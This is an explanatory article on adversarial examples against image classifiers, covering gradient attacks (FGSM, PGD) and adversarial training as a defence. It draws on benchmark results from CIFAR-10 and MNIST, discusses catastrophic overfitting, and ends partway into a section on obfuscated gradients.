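# Adversarial training as a defence against gradient-based attacks, and what those attacks reveal about neural networks

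## Adversarial examples and the attacks that follow the gradient

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the best-known cases, an attacker changes the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, and an image classifier that had labelled it correctly now mislabels it, often with high confidence. Adversarial training is a defence in which the developer generates adversarial examples against the current version of the model during training and trains the model to label them correctly. Researchers disagree about how far this protection extends and what the success of the attacks shows about neural networks.

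Attacks on learned classifiers are older than deep learning. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) cites an early case study of attacks on SpamBayes, an email filter. The study of adversarial examples in deep networks began in 2013, when a group mostly from Google and New York University searched for them.

### The discovery

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took a trained network and an image $x$ that it classified correctly, picked a wrong label, and looked for the smallest change $r$ that would make the network output that label for $x + r$. They measured the size of $r$ by its Euclidean length and required every pixel of the altered image to stay within the valid range. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they approximated it by using L-BFGS, a standard gradient-based optimisation routine,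 to minimise a weighted sum of the length of $r$ and the network's loss on the wrong label.

The search produced altered photographs of various things that looked unchanged to a person but were labelled "ostrich" by AlexNet, the network that had won the main image-recognition contest the year before. On images of handwritten digits, adversarial changes of average size 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), gave one network an error rate of 100%, while random Gaussian noise of the same size gave about 2%. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks with different architectures or different training data, a property researchers call transfer.

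Szegedy and colleagues suspected that the strong nonlinearity of deep networks caused adversarial examples, but a year later three Google researchers attributed them to too much linearity.

### Three datasets

Nearly all the measurements in this field come from three collections of labelled images. LeCun, Cortes and Burges distribute the first, MNIST (*THE MNIST DATABASE*), which has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. Each image is greyscale and has 28×28 pixels, or 784 numbers. Most pixels are close to pure black or pure white, which makes models trained on MNIST unusually easy to defend.

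CIFAR-10 is the usual test dataset. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplane, cat, frog and truck, with 10,000 set aside for testing. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image is a list of 3,072 numbers.

ImageNet is far larger. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the yearly contest based on it, which began in 2010. The commonly used version has more than 1.2 million images of 256×256 pixels in 1,000 classes, according to *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Computer-Aided Detection* (2016). A colour image of that size is a list of nearly 200,000 numbers.

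### Gradients, norms and threat models

A classifier with weights $\theta$ turns such a list $x$ into one score per class and outputs the class with the highest score. A loss function $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly the scores fit the correct label $y$. To train the network, a developer computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$. This input gradient has one entry per pixel value, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to compute the weight gradient in training, computes the input gradient just as efficiently.

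The attacker also needs a limit, since anyone can fool a classifier by replacing a cat with a truck. Researchers measure the change $\delta$ with a norm and cap it at a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$. Two norms dominate:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, and the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. Shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, about 0.031, gives an L∞ norm of 0.031 and an L2 norm of 1.74. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives an L∞ norm and an L2 norm of 1. A small L∞ budget therefore lets the attacker change every value slightly but none of them by much, whereas an L2 budget lets the attacker spread the change out or concentrate it.

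The usual L∞ budget on CIFAR-10 is by convention 8/255, or eight steps on the 8-bit brightness scale. Ideally, the allowed changes would be exactly those that leave the picture looking the same to a person, and a norm is a crude approximation of that. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, accept the L∞ norm as an approximation and call for richer notions of similarity. They also note that an attacker who may change every value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture uniformly grey, so no classifier can succeed against that attack.

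A threat model specifies what an attacker may change, which the norm and the budget limit, and what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither, and must either query the model and observe its outputs or build adversarial examples against a substitute model and hope that they transfer. Threat models also differ in the attacker's goal. A targeted attack, such as the one Szegedy and colleagues ran, aims at a particular wrong label, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label.

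Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a named attack and budget. The two can differ greatly. An MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained in the ordinary way had a clean accuracy of 99.2%, but its accuracy under a one-step attack was 6.4%.

### Why small changes add up

That one-step attack comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They started from a much simpler model than a deep network, a linear score

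$$s(x) = w \cdot x + b,$$

in which every input value has one weight and the sign of the total decides between two classes. Adding $\delta$ to the input shifts the score by $w \cdot \delta = \sum_i w_i \delta_i$. Under an L∞ budget the attacker may set each $\delta_i$ anywhere between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, independently of the others. Each term is then largest at $\delta_i = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$, where it equals $\varepsilon |w_i|$. So the worst possible shift is exactly

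$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} w \cdot \delta \;=\; \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|.$$

If there are $n$ weights with average magnitude $m$, this is $\varepsilon m n$. It grows in proportion to the number of inputs, although no single input changes by more than $\varepsilon$.

A linear classifier might score CIFAR-10 images using 3,072 weights, each either +0.01 or −0.01. The absolute values of the weights sum to 30.72. With $\varepsilon = 8/255$, the attacker can move the score by 30.72 × 8/255, or about 0.96. The attack can therefore move a correctly classified image from a score of +0.5 to −0.46, which flips its label.

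Suppose the attacker changes every value by the same 8/255 but picks each sign by tossing a coin. Each term in the sum is then either +0.000314 or −0.000314, and the terms mostly cancel. The expected shift is zero, with a standard deviation of √3072 × 0.000314, or about 0.017. To flip the label of an image with a score of +0.5, the shift would have to be almost 29 standard deviations below zero.

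The two perturbations are equally large in both the L∞ and L2 norms, and differ only in whether their signs match those of the weights. When the signs match, the 3,072 tiny effects add up to a total proportional to $n$, but when the signs are random, the typical total grows only with $\sqrt{n}$. For weights of equal magnitude, the ratio between these totals is $\sqrt{n}$, which is 28 for an MNIST image, 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and over 440 for a colour image of 256×256 pixels. For a typical shift of 0.96 in the score, random-sign noise would have to change each value by about 1.74, on a scale from 0 to 1. Testing a model with random noise therefore reveals little about its behaviour under attack.

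### The fast gradient sign method

A deep network is not a linear function, but close to a given input its loss is approximately one:

$$L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \delta \cdot \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y).$$

The input gradient now stands where the weight vector stood, and the same argument gives the best perturbation for the approximated loss. Goodfellow and colleagues named the result the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

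$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The attacker computes one gradient, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. In their best-known demonstration, Goodfellow and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda using a budget of $\varepsilon = 0.007$, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier from Google, labelled the original correctly but labelled the altered picture a gibbon.

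FGSM is exact for a linear model. A logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error misclassified 99% of the digits after an FGSM step of 0.25. For deep networks the method is only an approximation, but with the same budget on MNIST, a maxout network (a type of deep network from 2013) still misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its answers. A convolutional maxout network for CIFAR-10 had an error rate of 87.15% at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, though the pixel values had been rescaled, so this budget is not directly comparable to 8/255.

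FGSM can fail when its step is long, because the gradient at $x$ describes the loss only near $x$. Results on ImageNet fit this. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites FGSM error rates that stayed between about 63% and 69% as the budget grew from 2 to 32 on the 255-step scale. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, stress that FGSM was designed for speed rather than to find the smallest or most damaging change.

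### Projected gradient descent

The remedy is to take shorter steps and recompute the gradient after each. Alexey Kurakin and colleagues introduced an iterated version of FGSM in 2016, and Carlini and Wagner record that it produced better adversarial examples than the single step. Mądry and colleagues identified it with projected gradient descent, or PGD, a standard method for optimising a function within fixed limits. (The attacker in fact climbs the loss; the name comes from descending its negative.) One step is

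$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations. $\Pi$ is projection, which replaces a point outside the allowed region with the nearest point inside it. For an L∞ budget, the region is a box around the original image, and projection clips each value separately.

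On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained against an attack that took seven steps of size 2 and could change each pixel value by at most 8, on a scale from 0 to 255. A pixel value that was 100 in the original image could therefore move anywhere from 92 to 108. If earlier steps had brought it to 107 and the next step would raise it to 109, the attack would set it to 108.

1. The attacker computes the gradient at the current altered image. Suppose that the entry for this pixel is positive, so that a brighter pixel means a higher loss.
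2. The attacker adds the step size, and the value becomes 109.
3. This exceeds 108, so the projection returns it to 108. With a negative entry the value would have dropped to 105, and the projection would have left it alone.

The attacker does this to all 3,072 values at once. The attacker must also keep the result a valid image, so a value that started at 252 has to stop at 255, even though the budget would allow 260. Under an L2 budget, the projection works on the image as a whole. If the perturbation is longer than $\varepsilon$, the attacker shrinks all its entries by the same factor until its length equals $\varepsilon$.

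Seven steps of 2 add up to 14, which exceeds the budget of 8, so the attack can reach the edge of the box and then move along it as the gradient changes. Mądry and colleagues also started each run from a random point inside the box. An attacker with more time can restart from many random points and keep the most damaging result.

### What a failed attack leaves open

A successful attack proves that an input has an adversarial example, but a failed attack may have missed one. The box around one CIFAR-10 image has $2^{3072}$ corners, and a PGD run visits only a handful of points in it. For the linear score, we can calculate the worst shift exactly, so we know without running an attack that an image with a score above 0.96 is safe at that budget. Deep networks have no such simple formula for the worst shift.

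Mądry and colleagues tested the same adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network against several attacks at a budget of 8/255. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated the network's robustness by about ten percentage points, and a stronger attack than twenty-step PGD might lower the accuracy further. Accuracy was 64.2% under a black-box attack, which used seven-step PGD examples built on a separately trained copy of the network.

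They also cite an earlier defence by Uri Shaham and colleagues, which had a reported accuracy of 70% under FGSM with a budget of 0.7. At that budget an attacker can make every image the same uniform grey, so true robust accuracy could not have been much better than guessing. The reported figure was higher because FGSM had failed to find the adversarial examples.

A defence can also make a model's gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples, which is called gradient masking. Suppose a developer rounds every pixel value to one of a few levels before the image reaches the network. The output is constant between rounding thresholds, so the input gradient is zero and PGD stays where it started. A change that pushes enough pixels over a threshold may still flip the label.

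Without a mathematical proof, a measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy. The tightness of the bound depends on the effort put into the attack, so researchers now usually report results under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, instead of a single attack they chose themselves.

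## How adversarial training works and the case for it

Ordinary training lowers a network's loss on unaltered images. It does not directly lower the loss on slightly altered copies, so an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range can usually find a copy with high loss. Adversarial training instead lowers the loss on whichever copy within that limit has the highest loss.

### The min-max objective

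Mądry and colleagues stated the goal as a single optimisation problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation holds the weights $\theta$ fixed and finds the allowed perturbation that gives image $x$ the highest loss. This is the attacker's problem, which FGSM and PGD solve approximately. The expectation averages the worst-case loss over all images, and the outer minimisation chooses the weights that make this average as small as possible. Statisticians have studied problems of this form since Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s.

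The objective does not refer to any particular attack. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. If the worst-case loss on an image is below 0.69, the network gives the correct label a probability above one half under every allowed perturbation, so no attack within the budget can succeed. A low loss against PGD gives this guarantee only if PGD comes close to finding the maximum loss.

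### The training loop

In practice, the developer alternates between attacking the network and updating it. For each batch of training images:

1. The developer moves every image to a random point within its perturbation budget.
2. With the weights fixed, the developer runs PGD on each image.
3. The developer computes the loss on the altered images, using the original correct labels, and then the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights.
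4. The developer updates the weights with this gradient and discards the altered images.

Each update changes which perturbations fool the network, so the altered images quickly go out of date. A developer who generated a fixed set of adversarial examples before training would protect the network against those examples but leave it vulnerable to others nearby. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD only once per image in each batch, because it would start from a new random point the next time the image came up.

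### Why the gradient at the attacked image works

Step 3 treats the perturbation as a constant, although the worst perturbation depends on the weights and shifts when they change. A theorem that John Danskin published in 1967 justifies this. Write the worst-case loss on one image as $\phi(\theta) = \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$. If the gradient of $L$ with respect to the weights exists everywhere and is continuous, and a single perturbation $\delta^*$ attains the maximum, then

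$$\nabla \phi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y).$$

A toy loss with one weight and one input value shows why. Let the loss be $\theta\delta - \delta^2/2$, where $\theta$ is the weight and the perturbation $\delta$ lies between −1 and 1. At $\theta = 0.5$, the worst perturbation is $\delta = 0.5$, which gives a loss of 0.125. With $\delta$ frozen at 0.5, the loss changes by 0.5 per unit of $\theta$, so lowering $\theta$ to 0.4 would reduce the loss to 0.075. But the attacker can move to $\delta = 0.4$, which makes the worst-case loss 0.080. The attacker gains 0.005 by moving, and this gain shrinks with the square of the change in $\theta$, so the frozen perturbation gives the right slope for small changes.

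Neural networks violate the theorem's assumptions in several ways. One is that their loss has kinks, because common components such as ReLU units (which replace negative values with zero) and max-pooling (which keeps the largest of several values) change slope abruptly. Mądry and colleagues argue that training will almost never land on a kink.

PGD also finds local maxima, which may not be global. Mądry and colleagues argue that a local maximum is the true maximum of some smaller region around it, so the update still reduces the worst-case loss in that region. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) proves that, under further assumptions, training converges if the inner attack comes close enough to a maximiser.

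A less obvious problem arises when two perturbations of an image tie for the highest loss. Suppose that a network has two weights, and that the weight gradient is (1, 2) at the first perturbation and (1, −2) at the second. If the attack finds the first, the developer changes the weights by −0.01 × (1, 2). This lowers the loss by 0.05 under the first perturbation but raises it by 0.03 under the second, so the worst-case loss goes up. A change of −0.01 × (1, 0) would have lowered both by 0.01. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes this objection, which other researchers had raised in 2023. Mądry and colleagues overlooked ties in their proof. They showed that the worst-case loss rises along the gradient and concluded that it falls in the opposite direction, but this follows only when the worst perturbation is unique.

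The theory therefore does not guarantee that each update helps. But in Mądry and colleagues' experiments, the loss on newly generated adversarial examples fell steadily throughout training on MNIST and CIFAR-10. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) similarly says that Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply when the attack is inexact, but that the method works well in practice, at least against the kind of perturbation used in training.

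### What it does to a linear classifier

For the linear score $s(x) = w \cdot x + b$, the inner problem has an exact solution, because the worst possible shift is $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. Let $y$ be +1 or −1 for the two classes. The margin $m = y\,s(x)$ is positive when the classifier is right, and under attack it falls to

$$m_{\text{adv}} = m - \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|.$$

With a budget of 8/255, an attacker can subtract 0.96 from the margin of classifier A, whose weights have absolute values that sum to 30.7, and 0.31 from the margin of classifier B, where the sum is 10. Classifier A gives an image a margin of 0.8, so the attack lowers it to −0.16 and the label becomes wrong. Classifier B gives the same image a smaller margin of 0.6, but the attack leaves 0.29 and the label stays correct.

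The logistic loss, $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, on the unaltered image is 0.37 for A and 0.44 for B, so ordinary training selects A. On the worst-case image, the loss is 0.78 for A and 0.56 for B, so adversarial training selects B.

The formula also shows that adversarial training removes a weight $w_i$ when the average of $y x_i$ is smaller than $\varepsilon$ in absolute value. The weight adds $w_i$ times that average to the average margin, but the attack subtracts $\varepsilon |w_i|$, so the weight lowers the average margin under attack, however useful it is on ordinary images. A classifier that relies on thousands of faint cues of this kind can be very accurate and still fail under attack.

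Goodfellow and colleagues derived this loss in 2014 and compared it with L1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of $\sum_i |w_i|$ to the training loss. Weight decay penalises large weights however well the classifier is doing. Adversarial training subtracts the same sum from the margin inside the loss, so the sum has little effect once the margin is large. At a worst-case margin of 5, the logistic loss is below 0.01.

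### The loss landscape and the first-order conjecture

For deep networks, the case for adversarial training depends on how well PGD solves the inner problem. The loss is a complicated function of thousands of pixel values, and earlier researchers had expected maximising it to be intractable. Mądry and colleagues tested this by running PGD from many random starting points around the same image.

The loss rose quickly during PGD and levelled off after a few steps. Across 100,000 restarts for each of five images from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets, the final losses for each image were tightly clustered, with no outliers. The losses were also much lower for adversarially trained networks than for ordinary ones.

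The runs ended at different points. The maxima were about as far apart as two random points in the box would be on average, which is about 1.4 in the L2 norm for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The angles between the perturbations were close to 90°. Along the straight line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point in the box. Some successful perturbations pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, so a single gradient step would not have led to them.

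Mądry and colleagues concluded that an image has many distinct worst cases of nearly equal severity, and that PGD reliably finds one of them. They conjectured that no other first-order attack, one that uses only the gradients of the loss with respect to the input, would find significantly worse points. If so, a network that resists PGD will resist every first-order attack. They compared this with cryptography, where a system counts as secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can break it.

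Their restarts support the conjecture for PGD itself, but all 100,000 runs used the same algorithm and loss function. The runs would miss a narrow peak in the loss that PGD rarely reaches, and Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that isolated maxima with much higher loss might exist. Other researchers have since tested the conjecture with stronger first-order attacks.

### Accuracy under attack

The MNIST network had two convolutional layers and one large fully connected layer. Mądry and colleagues trained it at a budget of 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, using 40 PGD steps of 0.01. Its accuracy was 98.8% on clean images, 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under one run of 40-step PGD, and 89.3% under the strongest attack, which took 100 steps from each of 20 starting points. The strongest black-box attack used FGSM examples built on a network with a different architecture, and it reduced its accuracy to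 95.4%.

The network's weights show how it achieved this. Its first layer used only three of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter copies the image and sets every pixel below some threshold to zero, so a perturbation that leaves a dark pixel below the threshold has no effect. Thresholding loses little information because almost all MNIST pixels are close to black or white. Mądry and colleagues tried to build these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, but a simple PGD attack fooled it on every test image.

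Mądry and colleagues compared three ways of training the same wide residual network (a deep network with shortcut connections between layers) on CIFAR-10. The table gives their results at a budget of 8/255.

| Training images | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

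PGD training raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 3.5% to 45.8%, but lowered clean accuracy by about eight percentage points. The PGD-trained network's accuracy was 46.8% under an attack that used a different loss function, taken from Carlini and Wagner. Mądry and colleagues described this robustness as significant but far from satisfactory.

Larger networks did better under adversarial training on both datasets. A simple boundary may separate two sets of points, but a boundary that also avoids the box around each point may have to bend in many more places. Mądry and colleagues started with an MNIST network that had only two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and repeatedly doubled its size. The smallest networks learned to classify digits with ordinary training, but with PGD training they gave every image the same label. As the networks grew, the loss on adversarial examples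 fell. On CIFAR-10, making the layers ten times wider raised the PGD-trained network's clean accuracy from 79.4% to 87.3% and its accuracy under 20-step PGD from 43.7% to 45.8%.

### TRADES

Mądry and colleagues' objective asks the network to give the correct label to the altered image and includes no separate term for the original. In 2019 Hongyang Zhang and colleagues proposed an alternative called TRADES, which scores accuracy and stability separately:

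$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\delta \in S} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

Here $p_\theta(x)$ is the list of class probabilities that the network outputs for $x$, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two lists are identical and grows as they become more different. The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second term, which does not use the correct label, measures how far an attacker can move the network's output from its output on that image.

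Suppose a two-class network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on the original image and 0.6 on the altered one. The ordinary loss is 0.105 and the divergence is 0.226. With $\beta = 1$, the total is 0.33, most of which comes from the divergence. With $\beta = 6$, a common choice, the total is 1.46, and the divergence term accounts for over 90% of it. A developer can therefore use $\beta$ to choose how much clean accuracy to give up for stability. The training loop is otherwise the same, except that PGD maximizes the divergence instead of the loss on the correct label. PGD has to start from a random point because the divergence and its gradient are both zero at the original image.

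### The cost of the inner attack

Each PGD step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network. A ten-step inner attack uses ten of these pairs to build the adversarial examples, and updating the weights uses one more, so each update takes eleven pairs of passes, compared with one in standard training.

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) timed adversarial training on a single consumer graphics card. Mądry and colleagues' code for CIFAR-10, with its seven-step attack, took 4,966 minutes, or almost 83 hours. Wong and colleagues cut this to 69 minutes with techniques from a competition for fast training, mainly a better learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic. These techniques speed up ordinary training as well, so they don't reduce the time adversarial training takes relative to it. One pass through the training set took 105 seconds with seven-step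 PGD and 25 seconds with FGSM. A ratio of about four is expected, because seven-step PGD needs eight passes through the network per update and FGSM needs two.

FGSM training is therefore attractive, provided that one-step examples are good enough.

### Why early FGSM training failed

Goodfellow and colleagues trained on FGSM examples in the same paper that introduced the attack. They averaged the losses on each original image and its FGSM version, and their MNIST network's error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. They tested the network mainly against the attack used in training.

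In the CIFAR-10 results above, the FGSM-trained network had an accuracy of 95.1% under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD. It was more accurate on FGSM examples than on unaltered images, where it scored 90.3%. Alexey Kurakin and colleagues had named this effect label leaking. FGSM uses a simple formula to compute the perturbation from the correct label, so the perturbation can contain a pattern that identifies the label, and the network learns to use it.

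*Ensemble Adversarial Training*, a 2017 paper by Florian Tramèr and colleagues, attributes the failure to gradient masking. A network can reduce its loss on FGSM examples by becoming robust, or by developing a loss surface so sharply curved around each image that the gradient points in a harmless direction. FGSM training rewards both equally, but only becoming robust removes the adversarial examples.

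If a network masks its gradients, an attacker should do better with the gradients of a different network. Mądry and colleagues' transfer tests fit this prediction. Their FGSM-trained network correctly classified 95.1% of white-box FGSM examples, but only 53.7% of FGSM examples built on an ordinarily trained network of the same design.

Tramèr and colleagues proposed generating some of the training examples on other, fixed networks. The network in training cannot weaken these attacks by distorting its own gradients, because the attacks do not use them. This method improved resistance to black-box attacks, but Mądry and colleagues report that a white-box PGD attack still reliably fools such networks. Tramèr and colleagues also tried taking a small random step before the gradient step.

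### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues found that during FGSM training, accuracy under PGD can rise at first and then drop to zero, sometimes within a single pass through the training set. They named this catastrophic overfitting. It differs from robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack on test images declines gradually as training continues.

They also found that a better random start could prevent the collapse. With the usual FGSM step from the original image, their CIFAR-10 network had 0.0% accuracy under PGD at 8/255. When they started from a random point in the box, took a step of 10/255 and clipped the result to the box, accuracy was 46.1%, against 50.7% for a network trained with seven-step PGD. The collapse returned when they used a step of 16/255. They could partly rescue a failing run by stopping it early. After each pass through the training data, they tested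 the network with a short PGD attack on one batch, and they stopped training when accuracy suddenly fell. This gave 38.9% accuracy for training without a random start.

FGSM training had produced false robustness before, so Wong and colleagues checked two small MNIST networks with a method that determines exactly whether any perturbation within the budget changes the prediction, instead of running an attack. At a budget of 0.1, the verified robust accuracy was 96.8% with FGSM training and 96.7% with PGD training, so the robustness was real, at least for networks small enough to verify.

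They suggested that random starts helped by making the training examples more varied, since plain FGSM changes almost every pixel by the full budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tested this explanation by running PGD training with every pixel changed by the full budget. Accuracy under attack was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for normal PGD training, so variety did not explain the benefit of random starts.

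Andriushchenko and Flammarion's explanation is that a random start followed by clipping shortens the average perturbation, and a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. For a budget of 8/255, Wong and colleagues' recipe produces perturbations about as long as those of plain FGSM with a step of 7/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with that smaller step and no randomness, and reached 45.4%, compared with 45.6% for the random start and 36.4% for the full 8/255 step. They stopped all three runs early, before any collapse. The random start also stopped working at larger budgets, and accuracy fell to 0% at 10/255.

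To see what happens during the collapse, they measured gradient alignment, which is the cosine of the angle between the input gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in the box around it. A value of 1 means that the loss is linear there, in which case FGSM finds the exact worst perturbation. In one run at 8/255, the collapse came around the 23rd pass through the data:

| | Before | After |
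|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Until then, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% above the loss under FGSM. Single-step examples were nearly as damaging as multi-step ones, so training on either had almost the same effect. Once the loss stopped being locally linear, FGSM no longer found damaging perturbations, and the network was in effect training on harmless noise.

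The collapse can occur even in a shallow network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplifies pixel-level noise, and its weights had grown far larger than those of the others. Setting this filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse.

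### Remedies and their current standing

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty for low gradient alignment to the training loss. It prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 at budgets up to 32/255. But it requires differentiating through a gradient, which made training about three times slower than plain FGSM and lost much of the speed gained by using a single step.

Researchers have since proposed many methods that need less computation, often testing them on different networks and with different training schedules. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, reimplemented more than twenty and used each to train the same small residual network, without extra data. The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, averaged over three runs. N-FGSM starts from random noise larger than the budget. NuAT penalises differences between the network's outputs on original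 and altered images, and LIET removes information about the label during training.

| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.4% | 50.5% | 117 |
| PGD | 85.4% | 44.3% | 116 |
| NuAT | 81.0% | 50.1% | 49 |
| LIET | 80.7% | 50.0% | 43 |
| GradAlign | 79.4% | 48.0% | 94 |
| N-FGSM | 78.6% | 47.8% | 32 |
| FGSM with random start | 77.7% | 43.1% | 32 |
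| FGSM | 69.2% | 37.3% | 33 |

Pan and Yao conclude that good single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training, but this depends on which PGD result is the baseline. The single-step methods in the benchmark all use weight averaging, which replaces the final weights with a running average over recent updates, so the fair comparison is with PGD that also uses it. On CIFAR-10, PGD with weight averaging remains slightly ahead of every single-step method, though the best of them come within half a percentage point in less than half the time. Pan and Yao also helped develop LIET, so an independent replication would be useful.

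Plain FGSM scores above zero in this table because the benchmark keeps the version of each network that did best against ten-step PGD on held-out images, usually one from before the collapse. Some methods are still unreliable. Scores for FGSM with a random start had a standard deviation of 5.3 points between runs, and ELLE, which penalises nonlinearity in the loss, averaged 32.5% with a standard deviation of 25.3 points. NuAT did well on CIFAR-10 but reached only 14.4% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, where PGD with weight averaging reached 26.9% and LIET 26.6%.

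Andriushchenko and Flammarion described how the loss surface changes during the collapse, but researchers still disagree about why it happens. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that the network almost completely loses the features that several classes shared. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, liken the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which a network learns to respond to a hidden trigger pattern. In their analogy, the trigger is the FGSM perturbation.

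Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the weights every 100 batches during plain FGSM training. Between two of these checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Pan then measured the training loss and PGD accuracy along a straight line from the running average of the weights to the collapsed weights. The loss varied by at most 7.5%, but PGD accuracy fell by about three quarters. Because the training loss is almost the same for the robust and collapsed weights, its gradient does almost nothing to move the network back toward the robust ones. This is a better explanation of why the network fails to recover than of why the drift begins.

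The running average of the weights stayed robust throughout the collapse, at 44–46% accuracy. Pan therefore resets the weights to their average whenever accuracy under PGD on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best value. With a NuAT-like penalty in the training loss, this gave 50.5% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, level with PGD training with weight averaging. The result depended heavily on timing. In one run, raising the threshold to 10 points delayed the reset by one pass through the data, and the final accuracy was 7.9%. The method also fails with plain FGSM training, because the average eventually drifts too.

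Two of Pan's four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the resets, and none of the four runs with resets did. Pan notes that four runs without a collapse are statistically compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. In one collapsed run, accuracy on the held-out images stayed high while robustness on the test images disappeared, so a reset would not have triggered. Short attacks can also miss a collapse. As plain FGSM training collapsed, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% while ten-step PGD was defeating the network.

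## Whether the protection survives stronger attacks of the same kind

Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better than PGD under the same norm and budget. Several groups have since tested this by attacking adversarially trained networks alongside dozens of other defences. Many of the other defences lost nearly all their claimed robustness, while adversarially trained networks largely kept theirs.

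### How defences spoil the gradient

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that were presented as robust to white-box attacks without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on gradient masking, which resulted from their design whether or not their developers had intended it. Athalye and colleagues identified three ways a defence can mask gradients and found a way around each.

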